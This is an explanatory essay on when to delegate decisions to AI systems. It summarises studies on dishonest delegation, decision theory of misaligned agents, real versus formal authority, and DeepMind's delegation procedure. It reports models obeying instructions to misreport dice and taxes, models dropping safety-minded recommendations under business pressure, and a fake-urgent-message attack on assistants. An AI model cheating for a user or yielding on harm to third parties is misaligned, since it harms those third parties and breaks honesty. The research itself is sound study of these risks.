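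So far, the principal has wanted an honest result but struggled to describe it. A principal can also benefit from being vague. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people use vague instructions to get a machine to cheat for them.

Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point in the numbers that they or a machine reported. The rolls were the same for everyone and added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten reported sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had to use a simple program, in one of three ways:

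- **Rules.** They told the program what to report for each number on the die, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6".
- **Training data.** They chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One was honest, one cheated sometimes and one always reported a six.
- **A goal.** They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program then changed the reports until their total matched the setting.

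About 95% of the people who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules and 50% of those who chose training data. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the research, reports that only 12% to 16% of those who set a goal were honest. The results were similar in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to use the program and about half did.

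The figure for goal-setting partly reflects the design of the dial. Participants counted as honest only if they chose one particular position out of seven, which about 14% would have done by chance. Chance would also have put only about 14% at "maximize profit", but at least a quarter chose it. Köbis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. The dial therefore did lead to more cheating, but the share of honest people would probably have differed with three positions or twenty.

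Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can avoid telling the machine exactly how to do it. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not confirm it. The researchers asked participants about feelings such as guilt and found no clear pattern.

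In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a person and once for a language model. With the dice, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. The agents' responses were much less alike. The researchers also used a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and were supposed to give 35% of it to the Red Cross. The press release gives the share of agents that obeyed when the instructions asked them to cheat as much as possible:

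| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting dice | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income | 26% | 61% |

Many of the human agents stayed honest even though they would have earned a bonus for following the instructions. Three other models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also usually obeyed. All four models came out in 2023 or 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about how the models of late 2026 would behave.

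Köbis and colleagues then tried three kinds of message to stop the models from cheating. They reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, reminded it that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or prohibited misreporting under any circumstances. They put each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request.

A prohibition on misreporting, placed at the end of the request, worked best for both dice and taxes. With the dice, GPT-4 was usually honest after any of the messages, but the three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end. This is discouraging, because someone has to foresee a particular kind of cheating before they can write a rule against it. A company that runs an AI agent for millions of users cannot foresee every kind, for the same reason that nobody can write a contract that covers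 every situation.

In the hotel example, a traveller who gives a careless instruction ends up in the wrong hotel, but in the tax game the harm falls on someone else. If a taxpayer tells an agent to "maximize profit" and it hides income, the taxpayer gains and the Red Cross loses. A principal in that position has no reason to make the goal more precise, so somebody else may have to require it.

Köbis and colleagues recommend that designers avoid controls that make it easy for people to claim they did not know what the machine would do. They also want people to always be able to do the task themselves. In both the dice and the tax experiments, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would prefer to do so in future.

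## When is it reasonable to let an AI system decide?

If the agent has no preference of its own about hotels, the traveller deciding whether to let it choose one only has to ask how often it would choose correctly. A financial adviser who earns a commission on certain funds does have a preference, but many people hire such advisers because the advice is worth more to them than the commission costs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems.

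### Accuracy, values and reach

On one account, a principal should delegate a decision if the expected result is better than if the principal decided alone. The comparison depends on the agent's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its values (how closely its ranking of outcomes matches the principal's) and its reach (which options and situations are open to it). The principal may be uncertain about all three.

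One example is a closed box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. The principal can open it and take whatever is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so a principal who decides alone will always open it.

The agent knows more than the principal because it learns one value that is not in the box before it decides. Each of the three values is equally likely to be the one ruled out. If it is 8, the box must contain −5 or 3, which average −1, so it is better to leave the box shut. But the agent is biased. Compared with the principal, it either overvalues opening the box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal chances, and the principal cannot tell which. The table shows what the agent would do with each bias and with none.

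| Value ruled out | Average of the other two | No bias | Bias of +4 | Bias of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | Leaves shut | Opens | Leaves shut |
| **Average result for the principal** | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

The biased agent is worth 1.92 on average, halfway between 2.00 and 1.83, so the principal should decide alone. If the agent's bias were less than 1 in either direction, it would make the same choices as an unbiased agent and be worth 2.33, so the principal should delegate despite the agent's imperfect values.

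The size of a bias matters less than which choices it changes. The bias of +4 is larger than the bias of −3 but does less harm, because it only makes the agent open every box, which the principal would have done anyway. The principal also does not have to be sure of the agent's values to delegate. If the agent might have either no bias or a bias of −3, delegating would be worthwhile as long as the chance of no bias was above one third.

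An agent's greater reach can justify delegation even when the agent knows no more than the principal. In another example, the principal finds three kinds of box, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and earns 0.67 per box found by refusing the last kind. An agent with the same knowledge and values also finds two better kinds, worth 2.5 and 5, and earns 1.9 per box found. Even if the agent charged a fee of 1 per box found, the principal would still be better off delegating. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, for instance if an AI system can manipulate people in ways the principal cannot.

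### Trusting an agent with every decision

Delegating every decision, whatever it turns out to be, demands far more. If the agent shares the principal's values, the principal must have what Kevin Dorst and colleagues called total trust in its beliefs. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_π[ X | E(X) ≥ t ] ≥ t,

where E_π is the principal's expectation and E is the agent's. In words, if the principal learns only that the agent expects X to be at least t, the principal also expects X to be at least t. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent with the same values if and only if this condition holds.

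Suppose a weather program forecasts either an 80% or a 20% chance of rain. A farmer thinks the 20% forecasts are accurate but that it rains after only 60% of the 80% forecasts, so the farmer does not totally trust the program. If the farmer lets the program decide whether to take a bet that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, the program will accept after every 80% forecast, and the farmer should expect to lose 10 cents each time. But the farmer could sensibly let the program decide when to cover the hay, if covering it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 40%. Both 80% and 60% are above that threshold, so the decision is the same even when the forecast is too high.

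An agent can also be too cautious for total trust. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, an agent gives rain a 60% chance before every wet day and a 40% chance before every dry one. A principal who knows this, but would otherwise put the chance at 50%, can let the agent handle any simple bet on rain. But if a bet costs 90 cents, pays a dollar if it rains, and is available only on days when the agent gives rain a 60% chance, the agent will refuse it even though the principal knows it is going to rain.

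Herrmann and colleagues use the same device to prove their result about values. Suppose in some situation the agent would choose option b, while a principal who had learned the agent's beliefs and values would choose a. We can then construct a decision that offers a and b in that situation and makes no difference in any other. The principal would do better to keep that decision than to delegate it. So a principal willing to delegate everything must believe the agent ranks every pair of options as a fully informed principal would, which leaves almost no room for different values.

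Nobody faces every mathematically possible decision, so the theorem does not rule out a broadly useful assistant. But the more varied the decisions a principal delegates, the more likely the agent's values are to lead to a bad choice in at least one of them.

Both results assume that the principal and the agent maximise expected value, which Herrmann and colleagues accept is rarely true of neural networks. An agent's accuracy and values are also hard to estimate in practice. When low-stakes decisions come up often, the principal can delegate some, make others and compare the results. Trial and error is much less useful for a single decision that could bankrupt a company.

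### Signing off and deciding

A cautious principal might keep the final say and let an AI system only prepare the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why this may not keep the principal in control. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information. Giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the boss's control. They list overload and urgency among the factors that affect how much real authority a subordinate has.

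If an AI system recommends 200 purchases a day and a manager has to approve each one, examining them at two minutes each would take almost seven hours. Most managers would soon start approving purchases without reading them. The system would then have the real authority, even though the manager could reject any purchase.

Selecting the options gives a system even more control. If it reduces 200 job applicants to three, the manager makes the final choice but the system has rejected 197 people. A manager who satisfices, in Simon's sense, takes the first acceptable applicant and so gives up more control, because the order of the list determines which acceptable applicant is chosen. The manager could recover some control by reading a random sample of the rejected applications.

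### How far users can move a recommendation

A user who dislikes a system's recommendations can rewrite the prompt, but usually cannot retrain the model. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studies how much difference prompting makes. Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, defines the behavioural feasible set as the range of recommendations that a user can obtain within the limits set by the developer:

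F(x) = { p : D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ(x) }.

Here p₀ is how often the model recommends each option in situation x after a neutral prompt, and p is how often it does so after some other prompt. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and κ is the largest divergence that prompting can produce. If a model recommends one of two options 90% of the time after a neutral prompt, κ must be at least 0.51 for any prompt to make it recommend the other option more often. At 99%, κ must be at least 1.61.

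Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fitted developers' published aims, such as safety or honesty, and one that served a business objective. In one dilemma, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either stop and find the source or keep producing and monitor the levels. Each model answered 50 times after a neutral prompt and 50 times under each of three pressures: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. Park then counted how often a pressure made a model favour the business option in dilemmas where it had favoured the other one.

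| Model | Share of cases reversed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% |

Alignment training here means further training that developers use to make a model safer and more helpful. The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. A company's choice between them therefore affects which trade-offs it can get the model to reconsider.

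The comparison between the two Llama versions overstates how much flexibility the training removed. In the dilemmas that counted, the earlier version favoured the first option only 58% of the time on average, so a small change was enough to reverse its preference. A model that answered almost at random would also look flexible on this measure.

Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but testing three short statements of pressure is not enough to show that. A detailed company policy or a good argument might have influenced the models more. Resistance can also be useful, since a manager should not want a system that recommends ignoring contamination just because shareholders would like higher profits.

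A second experiment gives clearer evidence that training changes a model's priorities. Park asked both Llama versions to rank the interests of five groups in decisions such as how to cut costs. The earlier version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. After alignment training, the figures were 28% and 42%. Neither version weighted the groups equally, so a manager who used either one without testing it would have adopted its priorities without knowing them.

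### People and AI deciding together

Experiments from the early 2020s gave little support to the hope that a person and an AI system would decide better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combinations did worse when the task was to make a decision and better when it was to create something. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, they were more likely to succeed where people alone did better than the AI alone.

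A person who overrules an accurate AI system can make its results worse. Suppose the system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person reverses ten of its answers, three of which were wrong. The person has corrected three mistakes and introduced seven, so the score falls to 86. Overruling helps only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong, which is hard to achieve when the system makes few mistakes.

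*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. This may have made the problem worse, since people now outperform AI at fewer tasks.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports good evidence of gains when people and AI judge separately and a formula combines their answers. Researchers understand much less about when people gain from seeing the AI's answer and reacting to it.

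Separate judgements help because independent errors partly cancel out. If a person and an AI system each estimate a price with a typical error of 10, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 7. But if the person's typical error is 30, an equally weighted average has an error of about 16, which is worse than using the AI alone. Giving the person's estimate a weight of 10% would reduce the error to about 9.5. A formula for combining estimates therefore needs to give more weight to the more accurate judge. This may explain why, in the venture tournament, combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's produced a worse forecast than the model's ranking alone.

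*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that researchers should pay more attention to how people learn. People cannot learn when to overrule a system if they never find out which of their corrections were right.

### Google DeepMind's delegation procedure

Besides accuracy, a reason to involve a person is that somebody has to answer for the decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with a task. The delegator and the delegate can each be a person or an AI agent.

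Suppose a small firm wants AI agents to pay its suppliers. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. **Assess the task.** Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics to consider, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. Matching an invoice to an order is easy to check, while a bank transfer is hard to undo.
2. **Divide it into parts that someone can check.** If a part is too hard to check, the firm divides it again. Here the parts might be reading the invoices, matching them to orders and making the payments.
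3. **Assign each part.** The firm chooses an agent or a person and agrees on the limits of the job, how often to report progress and what happens if it cancels.
4. **Limit access.** The matching agent can read the orders but cannot move money. The paying agent can use the bank account only during the task, and a person has to approve large payments.
5. **Monitor the work.** For a routine part, the firm may look only at the result. For a long or critical part, it also follows the steps. It can automatically reassign a part that fails harmlessly, but a serious failure that nobody can undo should stop the work or bring in a person.
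6. **Check the result before accepting it.** The firm can inspect the work itself, hire an auditor or compare the answers of several agents. For some computations, it can require a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes software that could enforce limits like those in the fourth step. A permission might let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, and expire after a set time. The permission narrows each time one agent passes work to another.

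Tomašev and colleagues also specify who is liable for mistakes. If the matching agent passes some of its work to a third agent, the matching agent has to check that work and is liable to the firm for any errors. It can seek compensation from the third agent under the agreement between the two agents. Software has no money of its own, so in practice an operator, an insurer or a deposit paid in advance would have to cover the loss.

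In a long chain, the firm might still not be able to find out who was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn against making a human approver a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame without real control. Asking for approval too often can have this effect, because people stop reading the requests. The researchers would let low-risk work continue uninterrupted and demand more thought from the approver when the system is uncertain or something unexpected happens.

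The weakest step is dividing the task into parts that someone can check. This works for invoices, but many of the ill-structured problems that interested Simon cannot be divided this way. A company could check its market research, cost estimates and legal advice separately, find nothing wrong with any, and still develop a product that nobody wants.

### Agents that act without being asked

The DeepMind procedure starts when somebody has a task to delegate. In a theoretical paper, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (September 2026), Ferreira considers personal assistants that follow a user's affairs and decide for themselves when to act. The user gives such an assistant a mandate to act on their behalf, which records its goals, the scope and duration of its authority, and how much risk it may take. The user can revoke the mandate.

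In one of Ferreira's examples, an assistant overhears a colleague ask the user to send a revised report by Friday. Without being told to, the assistant notes the deadline, sees that the user's Friday is already full, sets aside time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. It waits for a break in the conversation before mentioning any of this. It does not send the report, because it is not allowed to send messages without the user's confirmation.

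The assistant acts only when the case for doing so exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises if an action is risky, if an interruption would be disruptive or if the assistant is uncertain, and it falls in an emergency. Ferreira acknowledges that attackers could lower the threshold with a fake message that seems urgent. To limit the danger, the assistant treats requests from people without authority over it as information, not instructions.

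Ferreira measures how far an assistant falls short of its mandate with a quantity called agency loss:

L = V(best authorised action) − V(action taken),

where V is the value of an action according to the mandate. If it is worth 10 to draft the outline and wait for a break, and 6 to interrupt the conversation at once, an assistant that interrupts has an agency loss of 4. An assistant that does nothing may also incur a loss. Sending the report without permission is a violation, and Ferreira counts it separately, so a good result cannot cancel it out.

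In both proposals, an agent cannot pass on more authority than it has. The proposals differ in what people have to check. The firm can compare its payments with its invoices, but a user cannot inspect a reminder that an assistant decided not to give. Ferreira therefore wants assistants to record important decisions to wait or do nothing.

A standing mandate also covers more varied decisions than a single task, which brings it closer to the kind of delegation that requires nearly identical values under Herrmann and colleagues' theorem. Hard limits such as the ban on sending messages reduce the damage that a difference in values can do, but they do not help with the choices the mandate still allows. Continuous monitoring also raises a problem of consent, since the colleague who asked for the report never agreed to let an AI system listen.

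### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should keep making some decisions themselves, no matter how well computers could make them. His examples included the work of judges and psychotherapists, which he thought requires understanding and wisdom that come from living a human life. A computer might reach the same verdict as a good judge, but in his view it would do so on a basis that people should not accept.

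Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that people may never choose to trust agents with moral decisions, but their reason is that present agents make such decisions badly. Better agents would remove that reason but not Weizenbaum's.

The best reply to Weizenbaum is that keeping machines from deciding harms people when the machines would make fewer mistakes. Suppose that human judges would convict 50 out of 1,000 innocent defendants and a machine would convict 20. Keeping the machine out of court would then mean 30 more wrongful convictions, and it is hard to see how those defendants benefit from a human having made the mistake. Human judges may also know very little about the lives of the people in front of them.

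A defender of the machine could add, less convincingly, that a judge would still hear every defendant and could overturn any verdict. A judge with too many cases might approve the machine's verdicts without examining them, and would then have only formal authority. A judge who often overruled a more accurate machine might bring back many of the mistakes it had prevented. A court may therefore have to choose between minimizing errors and having a judge who really decides.

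Herrmann and colleagues' method could allow for this choice by treating a human decision as part of the outcome and giving it a value. Weizenbaum would have objected that no gain in accuracy could make up for losing the human decision. His objection is plausible for decisions that matter mainly because a particular person makes them. For example, an apology means little if an assistant decided to make it and the person never thought about it. The objection is much less plausible for guilt, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and 30 wrongful convictions are a lot of harm to accept in order to keep the decision human. Sentencing involves both kinds of judgement. A court could let a machine estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend, and leave the judge to decide how much mercy to show.
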